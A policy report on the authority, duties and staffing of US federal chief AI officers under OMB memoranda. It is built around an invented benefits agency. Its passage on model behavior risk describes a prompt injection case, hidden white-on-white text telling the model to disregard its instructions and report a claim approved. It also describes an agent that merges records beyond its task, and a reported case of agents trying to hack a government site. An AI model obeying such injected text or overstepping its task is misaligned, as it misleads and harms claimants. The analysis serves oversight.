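# What US Agency Chief AI Officers Can Do About Model Behavior Risks

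## The chief AI officer role and the risks in question

Every US federal agency must name a chief AI officer (CAIO) to lead its use of artificial intelligence and oversee the risks. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets AI rules for agencies, issued the current rules for the post on April 3, 2025, in the memorandum *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21). The memorandum binds executive departments and independent regulators but does not cover AI that runs inside national security systems, so it applies most fully to civilian agencies.

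A chief AI officer is supposed to spread AI through an agency, but also to notice when a model has begun giving the public wrong answers and get something done about it. These duties are in tension. The rules are fairly clear that someone must catch and address wrong answers, but it is much less clear whether a chief AI officer has the means to do so.

### How the role arose

Congress and two presidents created the post in stages. The AI in Government Act of 2020 required OMB to issue guidance on how agencies use AI, and it still requires agencies to publish plans for complying with that guidance every two years until 2036. In December 2020 President Trump signed Executive Order 13960, which set principles for trustworthy AI in government. The Advancing American AI Act, passed in 2022 as part of a defense bill, wrote the use case inventory, a yearly list of each agency's AI uses, into law.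 None of these three measures created a position called chief AI officer.

President Biden ordered agencies to name chief AI officers in October 2023, with Executive Order 14110. The Office of Management and Budget provided the details the following March in *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or M-24-10, which gave agencies 60 days to name someone. The memorandum gave the officer 21 duties: ten about coordination, four about promoting innovation and seven about managing risk. The officer was to run a program for identifying risks, assess the risks of the agency's AI applications as necessary, and help other officials weigh AI risks when deciding whether to grant an authorization to operate, the formal security approval a federal information system needs before it runs.

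When Trump returned to office in January 2025, he revoked Biden's order, and three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. OMB nevertheless kept the post that Biden's order had created. Its memorandum M-25-21, which replaced M-24-10, again gave agency heads 60 days, this time to "retain or designate" an officer. Neither act of Congress mentions the title, so it now rests on OMB's memorandum.

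The emphasis of the role changed. The White House's *Fact Sheet* on the new policy described chief AI officers as "change agents and AI advocates, rather than overseeing layers of bureaucracy". That summary of the memorandum is a little too strong, and the same fact sheet still gives officers the task of mitigating risks from higher-impact AI. The two memoranda themselves are better evidence. The 2025 memorandum lists ten duties for the officer, down from 21 in the earlier one. Most of the risk work falls under one duty, which has five parts and covers only high-impact AI, meaning roughly AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that seriously affect people's rights, safety or access to services. Under that duty, the officer sets up processes for classifying, monitoring and reviewing such uses, keeps a central record of them, and oversees compliance.

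The 2025 text no longer lists carrying out risk assessments or helping with authorizations to operate among the officers' duties. It leans toward requiring officers to establish a process for evaluating models rather than to evaluate the models themselves. OMB also lowered the minimum grade for officers at smaller agencies from GS-15 to GS-14 on the federal pay scale. The dropped duties and the lower grade can be defended as clearing away paperwork, as the White House did.

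### The change of name in 2026

On September 29, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in executive branch language. Agencies must use the new term, or "SI", in correspondence, public communications, websites, reports and policy documents. The law firm Wiley Rein (2026), in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, noted that existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants stay as they are until someone amends them.

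The order's term "Super Intelligence" covers whatever an existing statute already calls artificial intelligence, including modest prediction software, whereas "superintelligence" ordinarily means a hypothetical intellect that surpasses the best human minds. Dickey (2026) explained in *AI by any other name?* that the order borrows the statute's definition and gives the president's science adviser 60 days to propose legislation with a new one. Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) put the deadline at November 28. M-25-21 takes its definition of AI from a different statute, the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019, and OMB had issued the memo before the order. The order therefore did not change the chief AI officer's duties.

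In October, an internal State Department cable extended the "super intelligence" wording to official titles but preserved legal language and historical records, according to *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026). A "chief super intelligence officer" would hold the same post as a chief AI officer, under the same memorandum. In early December, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) still found both "AI" and "superintelligence" on the websites of major departments, sometimes on the same page.

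### Model, system and use case

The federal rules depend heavily on three terms that people often use interchangeably. OMB defines an AI model as a component of an information system that uses computational, statistical or machine-learning techniques to produce outputs from inputs. In a chat tool, the model is the trained network that takes in text and returns text.

An AI system includes the model and the tools around it. OMB uses the definition in the Advancing American AI Act, which covers any software, application or tool that operates wholly or partly by AI. For a chat tool, the system includes the web page where people type, the standing instructions the agency gives the model, the documents the model can search, and any filter on its output. The statute excludes common commercial products with embedded AI, such as word processors and map navigation. That exclusion has probably become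 harder to apply since 2022 because word processors can now draft whole letters.

OMB never defines "use case" in M-25-21, although nearly every rule in the memorandum applies to one. OMB seems to use the term to mean a particular application of AI to an agency task, such as sorting incoming claims or drafting replies to the public. It makes sense to regulate at that level because the same model behavior can do much more harm in one use than in another. A made-up court citation wastes ten minutes in a brainstorming note, but in a letter denying benefits it may cause someone to lose their income.

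The choice has a drawback, however. If an agency buys one model and builds twelve use cases on it, a flaw in the model can surface in all twelve, and the officials answerable for each may see only how it affects their own. M-25-21 does not specifically assign any official to track a model across everything the agency has built on it.

### Model behavior risk

Model behavior risk is the risk that a model itself acts in a harmful or unintended way, which can happen even when the rest of the system is working as its builders intended. It does not include problems such as server outages or stolen passwords.

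The agency and figures in this example are invented. A federal benefits agency buys a chat model to answer the public's questions about who qualifies, what documents to send and when they are due. The model gives 40,000 answers a month. The vendor runs and updates it on its own servers. The agency's chief AI officer has three staff.

One risk is that a model will **invent facts**. For example, it might tell a claimant she has 90 days to appeal when the rule gives her 60. A language model builds its reply a small piece at a time, favoring continuations that its training has made likely, without looking up the rule in that step. Engineers can give the model the text of the rule, which makes this error rarer but doesn't rule it out. The wrong answer sounds as fluent and helpful as a right one, so the claimant has no particular reason to check it.

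**Instructions hidden in a document.** Another claimant uploads a letter as evidence. The letter contains an instruction, in white type on a white background, for the model to disregard its earlier instructions and tell the reader that the claim has been approved. The model receives the agency's standing instructions, the claimant's question and the letter as text, and it has no dependable way to distinguish instructions it should follow from text it should only read. Security specialists call this attack prompt injection. The person who planted the instruction could be someone other than the person asking the question.

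**An agent exceeding its task.** Suppose the agency later connects the model to its records so that it can update addresses. The system is now an AI agent, meaning the model takes actions through tools as well as producing text. A claimant asks it to correct one address. The agent finds two records that look like duplicates and merges them, which closes a live claim. Nobody attacked the system, and its permissions allowed every step, but the claimant had asked only for the address correction.

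Agencies can also be affected by AI agents they do not operate. Nextgov/FCW, the trade outlet that carried the State Department cable story, reported in a September 2026 headline that OpenAI agents had accessed data from the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission and had tried to hack an Education Department website. These were a developer's agents reaching government systems from outside, so a chief AI officer would have had no occasion to approve or test them.

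**A change after a vendor update.** The vendor replaces the model with a newer version under the same product name, while the agency's own software stays the same. The new version is better on average, but it answers certain eligibility questions that the old one passed to a human. The agency's test results on file are from the spring and cover only the old version.

### How far the official list of risks reaches

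In section 7 of M-25-21 OMB names seven factors that can create or worsen risks from the use of AI. In shortened form they are:

1. inaccurate or misleading outputs;
2. outputs that are unreliable, ineffective or not robust;
3. outputs that discriminate on the basis of a protected characteristic;
4. outputs that contribute to harmful or unsafe actions and decisions;
5. use of AI for tasks that suit it poorly, or in a context for which nobody intended it;
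6. use of AI where people reasonably expect a human to be responsible;
7. adversarial evasion or manipulation of the AI.

Invented facts, such as a wrong appeal deadline, clearly count as inaccurate outputs. If the model gives the right deadline on some days and the wrong one on others, its outputs are also unreliable.

Hidden instructions count as adversarial manipulation. OMB's example is someone deliberately causing an AI to misclassify an input, which suggests that its drafters had classification software in mind, but the general wording is broad enough to cover hidden instructions. However, the same section excludes risks to the privacy, security and confidentiality of data used as inputs to a model. If a hidden instruction makes the model misstate the status of a claim, the harm falls within section 7. If it makes the model reveal another claimant's file, the manipulation is still on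 OMB's list, but the leak falls under the agency's other privacy and security rules. Two sets of officials might therefore each see only part of the same incident.

The list barely covers the agent that merged the records. Four of the seven factors concern outputs, which suggests an AI that produces something that a person or process then acts on. The phrase about contexts the AI wasn't intended for comes closer, but OMB's wording describes AI "being inappropriately repurposed", which is something people do to a tool, and nobody did that in the invented case.

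Section 7 of M-25-21 opens with a definition of risk broader than the seven factors. It includes fully automated actions by AI and even background tasks that nobody notices, so an officer who wants to treat an agent that strays from its task as a risk can cite it. But a busy official who uses the seven factors as a checklist will ask whether the model's answers are accurate and fair, and may never ask which records it can change.

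The list omits vendor updates. Its factors cover an AI's characteristics and how people use it, but not changes to the AI itself. Elsewhere in the memorandum, OMB requires agencies to design their monitoring of high-impact AI to detect changes after deployment. It defines a "significant modification" as an update, or a change in the conditions of use, that meaningfully alters the AI's impact and makes earlier evaluations, training or documentation misleading. This definition is sensible but awkward to apply, because an agency can't tell whether an update was significant until it has learned of the update and measured its effects.

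In the invented agency, that would fall to very few people. At two minutes each, reading all 40,000 answers a month would take more than 1,300 hours. Three full-time staff doing nothing else have perhaps 480 hours a month between them, enough to read a little over a third. A reader who knew the appeals rule would catch the false deadline in any answer they read. The change in the model is harder to catch, because each answer may look reasonable alone, and the difference appears only when someone compares this month's answers with last month's.

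## What the officer may decide and what others decide

If the three staff at the invented benefits agency catch the false appeal deadline, their chief AI officer can do fairly little about it alone. The Office of Management and Budget requires these officers to carry out their duties "in coordination with appropriate agency officials", and M-25-21 left every other official's existing authority in place.

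None of the officer's ten duties in section 3 of the memorandum is a decision about a particular model or use. They are duties to set up processes, keep records, represent the agency and give advice. The officer's decisions come in section 4, on high-impact AI. The main choices about a deployed model fall out like this:

| Choice | The chief AI officer's part | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Excusing a high-impact use from a minimum practice | Grants, renews and revokes waivers | Chief AI officer |
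| Running a pilot without the minimum practices | Certifies that it may go ahead | Chief AI officer |
| Reclassifying a use as high-impact | Can reopen any determination | Chief AI officer |
| Finding that a presumed high-impact use is not one | Receives written notice | An "appropriate agency official" |
| Accepting the remaining risk of a use | Sets up the independent review | An official close to the work |
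| Authorizing the system to run | None listed | A senior official under the security rules |
| Approving the contract | Advises on AI investments | Chief information officer, at large agencies |
| Discontinuing a non-compliant use | Oversees compliance | "The agency" |

### Waivers, pilots and reopened determinations

A waiver excuses one high-impact use from one or more of the seven minimum practices, such as testing before launch. To grant one, the officer must find in writing, based on a risk assessment of that system in that setting, that following the practice would either increase risks to safety or rights overall or create an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations. The officer consults colleagues but may not delegate the responsibility. Each waiver needs a new certification every year, and the officer can revoke it at any time. OMB must be notified within 30 days when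 an officer grants or revokes a waiver.

The rules are looser for pilots, which are exempt from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them. Where possible, people who deal with the AI must be able to opt in and out, and the agency should still apply the practices where practicable. OMB doesn't say how many users or months count as "limited". A trial that answers 40,000 questions a month might seem small compared with a national phone line, even if checking the answers would be a very large job. The ban on delegation covers only waivers, so an officer could apparently let a deputy certify pilots.

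The chief AI officer's most useful power against a misbehaving model is to reopen a determination that a use isn't high-impact. OMB presumes that certain kinds of use are high-impact. An agency official who thinks one of them isn't must document the reasons and notify the chief AI officer, but doesn't need the officer's agreement. The officer may revisit the determination at any time and conclude that the use is high-impact.

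Suppose a manager at the benefits agency had written that the chat tool only informs claimants and decides nothing. After the false deadline is discovered, the officer could reopen that finding, on the grounds that people rely on the tool to decide whether they can still appeal. The minimum practices would then apply, and if the tool did not meet them, the agency would have to discontinue it safely.

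This is the closest OMB came to letting the officer halt a system, and it is indirect. The duty to discontinue falls on "the agency", but the sentence introducing it makes "agencies and their CAIOs" responsible. An officer could read that as authority to give the order, while the manager who runs the tool could just as reasonably reply that the order must come from the agency head. OMB did not settle the question, but an agency head can, because M-25-21 sets a minimum for the officer's authority and does not prevent an agency from adding an explicit power to halt a system.

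### What processes and advice are worth

The duty to establish processes gives the officer more influence than it may seem to. In designing the monitoring process for high-impact AI, the officer can require program offices to submit a sample of answers every month, or to report a vendor's update within a week of learning of it. Such a rule could have revealed the changed model in the invented agency without the officer needing anyone's permission to investigate. This influence is limited to high-impact AI, since M-25-21 does not require the officer to set up monitoring for other uses. It also depends on program offices following the process.

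The officer mostly advises on money and staffing. OMB makes the officer the agency head's senior AI advisor and asks the officer to advise the head and the chief financial officer on the resources needed to carry out the memorandum. The officer also advises on workforce training and supports efforts to track AI spending. If the benefits agency needs ten more people to read the chat tool's answers, the chief AI officer can argue for hiring them, but someone else controls the budget.

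### Who accepts the risk

Some risk remains in any high-impact use after testing and safeguards, and someone has to accept it. OMB wants officials "at the lowest appropriate level" to identify, reduce and accept risk, and it encourages agencies to choose people who are accountable for the result of the work. In the benefits agency, that would probably be the manager of claimant services. She knows the appeals rule, hears the complaints and can't easily blame a committee. But the chat tool is also shortening her backlog, which gives her a reason to accept the risk.

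The main check on the manager is an independent review, and the chief AI officer must set up the process for it. The reviewer works in the same agency but did not help develop the AI. The reviewer's comments go into the impact assessment, and the manager must have them when she accepts the risk. But she doesn't have to answer them, and OMB doesn't require the chief AI officer to countersign her acceptance.

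Letting lower-level managers accept risks works reasonably well for a problem confined to one program, such as a wrong appeal deadline. It works less well for a flaw in a shared model, because twelve managers may each accept a small risk without anyone adding up or accepting the total. The chief AI officer keeps the inventory of uses and so is best placed to notice this, but noticing it doesn't give the officer the right to overrule the managers' decisions.

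OMB specifies in a footnote that accepting the risk of an AI use does not replace the security authorization to operate, so the chat tool may need both approvals. Security reviewers broadly assess whether the system protects its information and withstands attack. The manager still has to judge whether this use of the model is acceptable, because a secure tool can wrongly tell claimants they have 90 days.

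The gap between the two processes may narrow. Federal News Network's *OMB seeks to once again empower agency CIOs* reported in February 2026 that Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer at OMB, wanted a "comprehensive redesign" of system authorization to suit cloud and AI systems. OMB had already told agencies in M-25-21 to revisit their authorization policies. Neither step made the chief AI officer a signatory to the security approval.

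### The governance board

The 24 large agencies listed in the Chief Financial Officers Act, which include the cabinet departments, must each have an AI governance board. An official at the level of deputy secretary chairs the board, and the chief AI officer is vice-chair. The board must include representatives from the offices responsible for technology, cybersecurity, data, budget, statistics, law, privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. Staff from procurement and from the programs using AI join when relevant. Agencies may use an existing body as the board, and smaller agencies don't need one.

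OMB asks the board to "coordinate and govern" AI issues but reserves no particular decisions to it and sets no voting rule. The board is useful to the chief AI officer mainly because its chair, a deputy secretary, can usually tell a bureau to switch off a chat tool. As vice-chair, the officer is well placed to ask for that. The board also brings together officials who might otherwise each see only part of a prompt injection incident. But OMB doesn't specify how often a board must meet, and one that meets every few months is poorly suited to handling a model that has just started giving wrong answers.

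### The chief information officer's hold on contracts

The Federal Information Technology Acquisition Reform Act of 2014 already barred large agencies from entering a technology contract without their chief information officer's review and approval. In early 2026, OMB moved to strengthen that power. Barbaccia told chief information officers that they would have "ultimate decision-making authority" over their agencies' technology purchases, according to Federal News Network. OMB then issued memorandum M-26-10, Vought's *Reinforcing Transparency, Accountability, and Oversight of Federal Technology* (2026), on March 31.

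The memorandum restated the approval rule and added monthly reports to OMB from May to October 2026, a period OMB could extend. In these reports, chief information officers had to list every technology contract they personally approved, and any that a delegate approved if it directly supported digital services to the public. The benefits agency's contract for its chat model would fall into one of those groups. The Department of War was exempt from the reports. GovCIO Media's *White House Memo Centralizes IT Contract Oversight Under CIOs* reported that Barbaccia presented the approval step as a way to eliminate "shadow IT", technology that offices buy without the chief information officer's knowledge.

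M-26-10 does not mention chief AI officers. This hardly matters where one person is both chief AI officer and chief information officer, as OMB allows, because an officer who distrusts a model can refuse the contract as chief information officer. Where two people hold the posts, the chief AI officer has to persuade the chief information officer to refuse it. The chief information officer also has a legal duty to monitor how technology programs perform and to advise the agency head on whether to continue, modify or terminate them. A chief AI officer with good evidence that a model is failing would therefore do well to take it to the chief information officer first. If the two disagree, the obvious person to take the dispute to is the deputy secretary or the agency head.

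Contract approval has a weakness as a control on model behavior because it happens only when the agency signs or renews. A vendor can often replace the model mid-contract without a new agreement, which leaves the chief information officer nothing to approve. M-26-10 requires agencies to seek more information from vendors about prices and how much the agency uses the product, but an agency could comply fully and learn nothing about the model's answers.

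### The Council and OMB's leverage

Chief AI officers from the 24 large agencies sit on the Chief AI Officer Council, along with representatives of the White House science office and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. OMB's director or a senior OMB official chairs it, and the chair may add other agencies. The Council coordinates AI use across the government and develops shared templates and technical resources. It could be a good place for one agency to warn the others about a faulty model update, since many of them buy from the same vendors, but OMB didn't list that among the Council's tasks. The Council has no stated power to direct an agency. It expires on April 3, 2030, five years after OMB issued M-25-21, unless OMB's director extends it.

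Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026), in *From governance to execution in federal AI policy*, compared the Council's members under Biden and Trump. They identified 17 earlier members and nine current ones, and described the current group as weighted toward cybersecurity, data and operations. They found that 89% of the current members had come from a government job, against 19% of the earlier ones. The shift in background may be real, but these numbers don't establish its size. The researchers classified Biden-era members by the job they held before joining and Trump-era members by their current job, which would tend to produce such a difference by itself. Their lists also include two secretaries of state, Antony Blinken and Marco Rubio, and the nine current members they identified are far fewer than the 24 officers entitled to a seat.

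OMB mostly monitors agencies. It receives their compliance plans, inventories and notices of waivers, can request the determinations they make when classifying their AI uses, and may hold periodic accountability reviews. Agencies must also publish summaries of their determinations and waivers, so outsiders can see some of this information.

M-25-21 sets no penalty for an agency that fails to comply. OMB's staff have informal leverage, since they help prepare the president's budget and a department rarely wants a quarrel with them. But that leverage depends on OMB hearing of the failure and caring about it. The memorandum also creates no rights for the public, so the claimant who missed her deadline could not enforce the memorandum against the agency and would have to rely on the ordinary rules for appeals.

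### National security systems and intelligence agencies

M-25-21's exclusion for national security systems applies to individual systems rather than whole agencies. A department can run a public chat tool that the memorandum covers and a classified analysis tool that it doesn't, perhaps with the same underlying model. Its chief AI officer might then learn of a fault through the public tool but have no role under the memorandum in fixing the classified one.

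OMB encourages intelligence agencies to follow its rules for high-impact AI but does not require them to, even for AI outside national security systems. The chief AI officer's powers over waivers, pilots and determinations come from those rules, so an officer at an intelligence agency does not get these powers from OMB.

President Trump changed the policy for the excluded systems on June 5, 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) replaced a Biden-era memorandum and gave OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems 90 days to write a new governance policy for AI in national security systems, keeping it as consistent with M-25-21 as they judged appropriate. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, objected in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the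 memorandum paid only "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy.

The order is stricter than the civilian rules on vendor updates, though. It directs national security agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable or materially modify an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. M-25-21 has no equivalent, and such a clause would have helped the benefits agency a good deal. The White House made commanders, directors and agency heads responsible for meeting the order's civil liberties obligations, and did not mention chief AI officers.

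### Whether any statute creates the post

No statute creates a chief AI officer at every agency. Section 6303 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2024 established the post at the State Department, as recorded in *Establishment of the Chief Artificial Intelligence Officer of the Department of State*, an entry in AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies. At other agencies, the post depends on OMB memorandum M-25-21, which OMB still listed in July 2026 with no replacement. OMB could abolish the post at those agencies by issuing a new memorandum.

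Several members of Congress have tried to give the chief AI officer role a firmer basis in law. Senator Gary Peters introduced the AI LEAD Act (U.S. Senate, *S. 2293*, 2023) in July 2023 with Republican John Cornyn's backing, and a Senate committee approved it that month. A House version followed in June 2024, according to Government Executive's *Senate bill mandating agency chief AI officers gets House companion* (2024). A second Senate bill from the same Congress would have gone further, requiring contract terms on matters such as reporting adverse impacts as well as chief AI officers, according to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Report 118-291*. Neither bill became law before that Congress ended.

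Representative Ted Lieu revived the idea in April 2026 with the U.S. House of Representatives' *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026). One subtitle shares the AI LEAD Act's name and covers agency AI officers, a council and reports by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. The bill also has a sunset clause. It went to seven House committees, and PolicySoup's *H.R. 8516 (119th)*, a bill-tracking page, listed it as still in committee.

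A narrower proposal would create a chief AI officer for the whole intelligence community. The House intelligence committee approved a bill to do this in July 2026, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026). Biden's director of national intelligence had named someone to such a role without a statute. By the time of the bill, Federal News Network found it unclear whether anyone still held the role, which illustrates what can happen to a post that exists only by appointment.

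A statute would make the post harder to abolish, but wouldn't necessarily give the officer more authority. Congress could write today's advisory duties into law and leave the officer as dependent on the chief information officer and the deputy secretary as before.

### Whether promoting AI conflicts with overseeing it

Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* described the officer's two tasks as ensuring compliance and championing the agency's AI strategy. Officers have had both tasks since the Biden administration, so the conflict between them predates Trump's second term.

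Denford and colleagues called the current approach "adoption-led governance". They argued that agencies once gave legal and oversight staff more say over the pace of deployment but now expect them to ease it, and that chief AI officers are judged mainly on successful implementation. They inferred this from policy documents and career histories and did not use officers' performance reviews.

Barbaccia's own measures support it. By January 31, 2026, all the large agencies had deployed at least two large language models for two distinct uses, at least as pilots. Federal News Network reported that in the next phase he planned to collect data on obstacles, best practices, return on investment and ways to cut procurement costs. The list does not include wrong answers or harm to the public.

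The officer can let a use go ahead with fewer safeguards by granting a waiver or certifying a pilot. Reopening a determination or revoking a waiver does the opposite, and may slow down a project the officer has been urging the agency to adopt. An officer who wants good adoption figures therefore has reason, even when acting in good faith, to use the first two powers freely and the other two sparingly.

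An officer who mainly says no is likely to hear about projects late, if at all. OMB told agencies to "redefine AI governance as an enabler of effective and safe innovation", which makes practical sense. A program manager who expects help with a contract or a data problem will call the chief AI officer before anything is built, when it is easy to keep an agent from getting permission to merge records. A manager who expects a veto may describe the project as ordinary software to avoid review. Since the officer has few vetoes anyway, learning about projects early may be more useful than another formal power.

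The argument is persuasive for the period before launch, although it rests on a plausible account of how offices work and not on data on when managers actually consult the officer. It is much weaker after launch. Once the chat tool is running and the agency has announced it as a success, the officer who championed it has to tell the deputy secretary that it has been giving people the wrong deadline. Being consulted early does nothing to make that conversation easier, and may make it harder, because the officer helped design the tool. OMB requires the reviewer of a high-impact use to have had no part in developing it, but sets no such condition for the chief AI officer, who oversees compliance after launch.

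## Who holds the post and what staff they have

At several large agencies, it is hard to find out who the chief AI officer is. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) noted that AI.gov no longer carries its catalogue of chief AI officers by agency. The Chief AI Officers Council's *Leadership & Members* page lists departments without their officers' names. Robles, DiMolfetta and Kelley reported in *Greg Barbaccia to return to Palantir after leaving government* (2026) that Barbaccia, who led the Council, was about to leave for the software company Palantir.

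### The roster in October 2026

The most useful public list is *Who’s in Charge of AI and SI at Top Federal Agencies*, which the trade outlet GovCIO Media & Research pieced together from agency web pages, compliance plans and LinkedIn profiles. It was last updated on October 19, 2026, and has 25 entries apart from the White House. Two of them, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), are parts of larger departments. An agency can appear in more than one row below.

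| Status | Entries | Rule for counting | Agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No name | 7 | "Unknown" or "N/A" in place of a name | CISA, Energy, Homeland Security, Housing, Justice, Social Security, National Archives |
| Name in doubt | 3 | The entry itself gives a reason to doubt the name | Interior, National Science Foundation, Office of Personnel Management |
| Acting | 7 | "Acting" before the AI title | Health, NASA, National Science Foundation, Office of Personnel Management, State, Transportation, Veterans Affairs |
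| Combined | 10 | The same person currently holds another chief technology, information or data post | Agriculture, Commerce, Education, Environmental Protection Agency, Federal Trade Commission, Health, Labor, NASA, State, Transportation |

Ten of the 25 posts were therefore vacant or unclear. "Unknown" means only that GovCIO's journalists could not identify an officer. The Energy Department, for example, has a deputy chief AI officer, but they could not name its chief. At Homeland Security and at Housing and Urban Development, the last known officer was also the chief information officer. Both departments now have a new chief information officer, and GovCIO could not tell whether that person also took over the AI post. Combining the posts creates a risk that an agency will fill the older one and let the newer one lapse without anyone deciding to.

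These are important agencies. Homeland Security and Justice use AI in law enforcement, and Social Security is about the closest real equivalent to the hypothetical benefits agency.

The count of ten combined posts is conservative. It includes Transportation's "chief data and AI officer", because chief data officer is a separate post in law, but excludes the War Department's "chief digital and artificial intelligence officer". Only four entries show a confirmed, permanent officer with no second post: War, Treasury, the General Services Administration (GSA) and the FDA. But GovCIO Media & Research's *Why Federal Tech Leaders Are Wearing Many Hats* listed Treasury's officer as also counselor to the secretary, and Langevin's *Who Governs Government AI?* (2026) referred to GSA's chief data officer and chief AI officer as one position. The War and FDA titles cover technology in general. The roster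 may not include anyone whose only job is chief AI officer.

Turnover is also high. Between January and October 2026, at least seven of the 25 agencies lost the person in charge of AI or learned that the person was leaving. The National Science Foundation's previous acting officer served for nine months. An officer who arrives in September did not see how a model behaved in the spring and has to rely on whatever test records the previous officer left.

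### The 2024 baseline

Two years earlier, the large agencies looked much better. In *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates*, Wang, Suzgun and colleagues (2025) looked for chief AI officers at 266 federal agencies, using information that was public on October 20, 2024. The researchers came mostly from Stanford and worked with the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies operate. They checked each agency's AI web page, then AI.gov, then two search engines, and finally agencies' published compliance plans. They also interviewed some officers anonymously.

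Researchers found named officers at 80 of the 266 agencies, including all 24 of the large ones. That share understates coverage, because many of the 266 are bureaus that may rely on their parent department's officer. By October 2026, GovCIO's journalists could not name anyone in the post at five of the 24 large agencies: Energy, Homeland Security, Housing, Justice and Social Security. Agencies may have disclosed less, and the journalists may have searched less thoroughly than the researchers did. But reduced disclosure is unlikely to explain all of the decline, because four of the five entries record the departure of the last person in charge.

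Of the 80 officers, 71 (89%) held another senior role at the same time. The most common was chief information officer, at 29%, followed by chief data officer, at 15%. On the 2026 roster, ten of the 15 officers whose names are not in doubt (67%) held a second post. The lower share probably doesn't reflect an improvement, because Wang and colleagues counted any other executive or administrative role and searched biographies for such roles.

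Only the Justice Department had hired its officer from outside government. It appointed Jonathan Mayer, a computer science professor, who left in early 2025, and Justice is now one of the "Unknown" entries. The Stanford finding is hard to reconcile with that of Denford and colleagues, who traced 19% of Biden-era council members to government jobs, but their list also included White House officials, so the two studies counted partly different people. The Stanford figure is the better guide to who runs AI at an agency.

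Wang and colleagues found that 32 of the 80 officers had a first degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, 34 had one in another field, and 14 had no public record of their education. Three held doctorates in computer science. Forty-five had worked in technology outside government, but fewer had worked specifically on AI. One officer told the researchers that there was too little knowledge of AI within the Council.

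Degrees are a weak guide to whether someone can oversee a model. A lawyer who knows the appeals rule may spot a false deadline in a model's output sooner than an engineer would. Still, most of these officers came from information technology, cybersecurity and data management, where software usually behaves the same way from one day to the next. Several interviewees said that their agencies did not understand how AI differs from traditional software.

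Chief AI officers don't seem to become AI specialists after leaving the post. In October 2026, Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?* found that the job mostly reinforced the existing careers of 27 former officers rather than redirecting them. This is consistent with how agencies usually fill the post, by adding it to an existing executive's duties. An information technology executive who expects to remain one has limited reason to spend their own time learning how to evaluate language models, though career paths alone can't show how well any of the 27 did the job.

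### One person, several jobs

The officers whom Wang and colleagues interviewed gave practical reasons for combining the chief AI officer post with another. Deadlines were short and money was tight. An existing executive already knew the agency's systems and data, and colleagues might resist adding another senior executive. At a small agency, the AI work might not be a full-time job.

Taka Ariga served at the same time as chief AI officer, chief data officer and director of enterprise data and AI at the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency. He told GovCIO Media & Research that combining the roles could bring faster decisions and clearer accountability. Nick Hart, who heads the nonprofit Data Foundation, said it also gives AI decisions to someone who understands how good the agency's data is.

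The best argument for combining the chief AI officer's post with another is that it can give the officer direct access to what is needed when a model misbehaves. A chief AI officer who is also chief information officer controls the contract, can order staff to pull the system's logs, and can find money for a test, while an officer with only the AI title has to ask another executive for all of this. But the argument depends on which jobs an agency combines. Only four of the ten combined posts on the October roster include the chief information officer's job: Commerce, Health, Labor and the Federal Trade Commission. Four others combine the AI post with chief data officer, and two combine it with chief technology officer. A chief data officer may be able to get the records but has no comparable control over the contract.

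The argument against combining the post with other jobs is mostly about time. Ariga, who held three jobs, said that "while responsibilities multiplied, time did not", and that constant firefighting could crowd out strategic thinking. Officers at larger agencies told Wang and colleagues that the volume of AI work, along with questions from Congress, auditors and the press, could strain someone with another full-time job.

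Among these competing demands, model behavior is especially likely to be neglected. When the payment system goes down, the chief information officer hears about it within minutes. When a chat tool tells claimants they have 90 days to appeal and the real deadline is earlier, no system fails, and the first complaint may arrive a month after someone misses the deadline. A busy executive will sensibly deal with outages first, and there are usually enough of them that model behavior keeps getting postponed.

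There is little good data on how common or harmful the overlap is. GovCIO found overlapping technology roles at 11 or more of the 15 cabinet departments, but its count includes combinations that don't involve the chief AI officer. Hart cited a survey by the Data Foundation and the consulting firm Deloitte in which 30% of responding chief data officers also served as chief AI officer and work with outside groups had declined. But only 12% of the 189 people surveyed replied, or about 23, so the 30% represents at most about seven people.

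Combining the post with the chief information officer's seems defensible if a full-time deputy handles AI risk. The deputy would have time for the work and could rely on the chief information officer's authority. Without a deputy, the chief information officer may never look at the model's answers. OMB lets agencies decide whether to combine the posts, and Langevin pointed out that its policy sets no minimum standard for the officer's resources.

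### How many people work for the officer

The invented agency's staff of three is realistic. Wang and colleagues read agencies' budget requests for fiscal year 2025 and found that only 20 agencies had asked for staff to support the chief AI officer. Outside the Defense Department, the requests ranged from one to nine full-time positions. Defense requested $435 million for its chief digital and AI officer, while the other agencies' requests for running the office averaged $270,000, enough to pay one or two experienced technologists at current federal salaries.

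These figures come from budget requests, so some of the offices may have received less. Others may have had more help than the figures suggest, because an AI officer who is also chief information officer can borrow staff from the information office without listing them under AI. Even so, the Commerce Department described AI governance as "broadly unfunded" in its compliance plan.

These requests came before the staff losses of 2025. The federal workforce shrank by about 10% between December 2024 and December 2025, from 2.31 million to 2.07 million, according to Pew Research Center (2026). Nextgov/FCW's *Agencies lost around 20,000 tech workers last year* (2026) used OPM data to count departures in information technology management, computer science, computer engineering, data science and telecommunications. From January 20 to the end of 2025, 19,519 people left these jobs. After new hiring,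 the net loss was 17,228.

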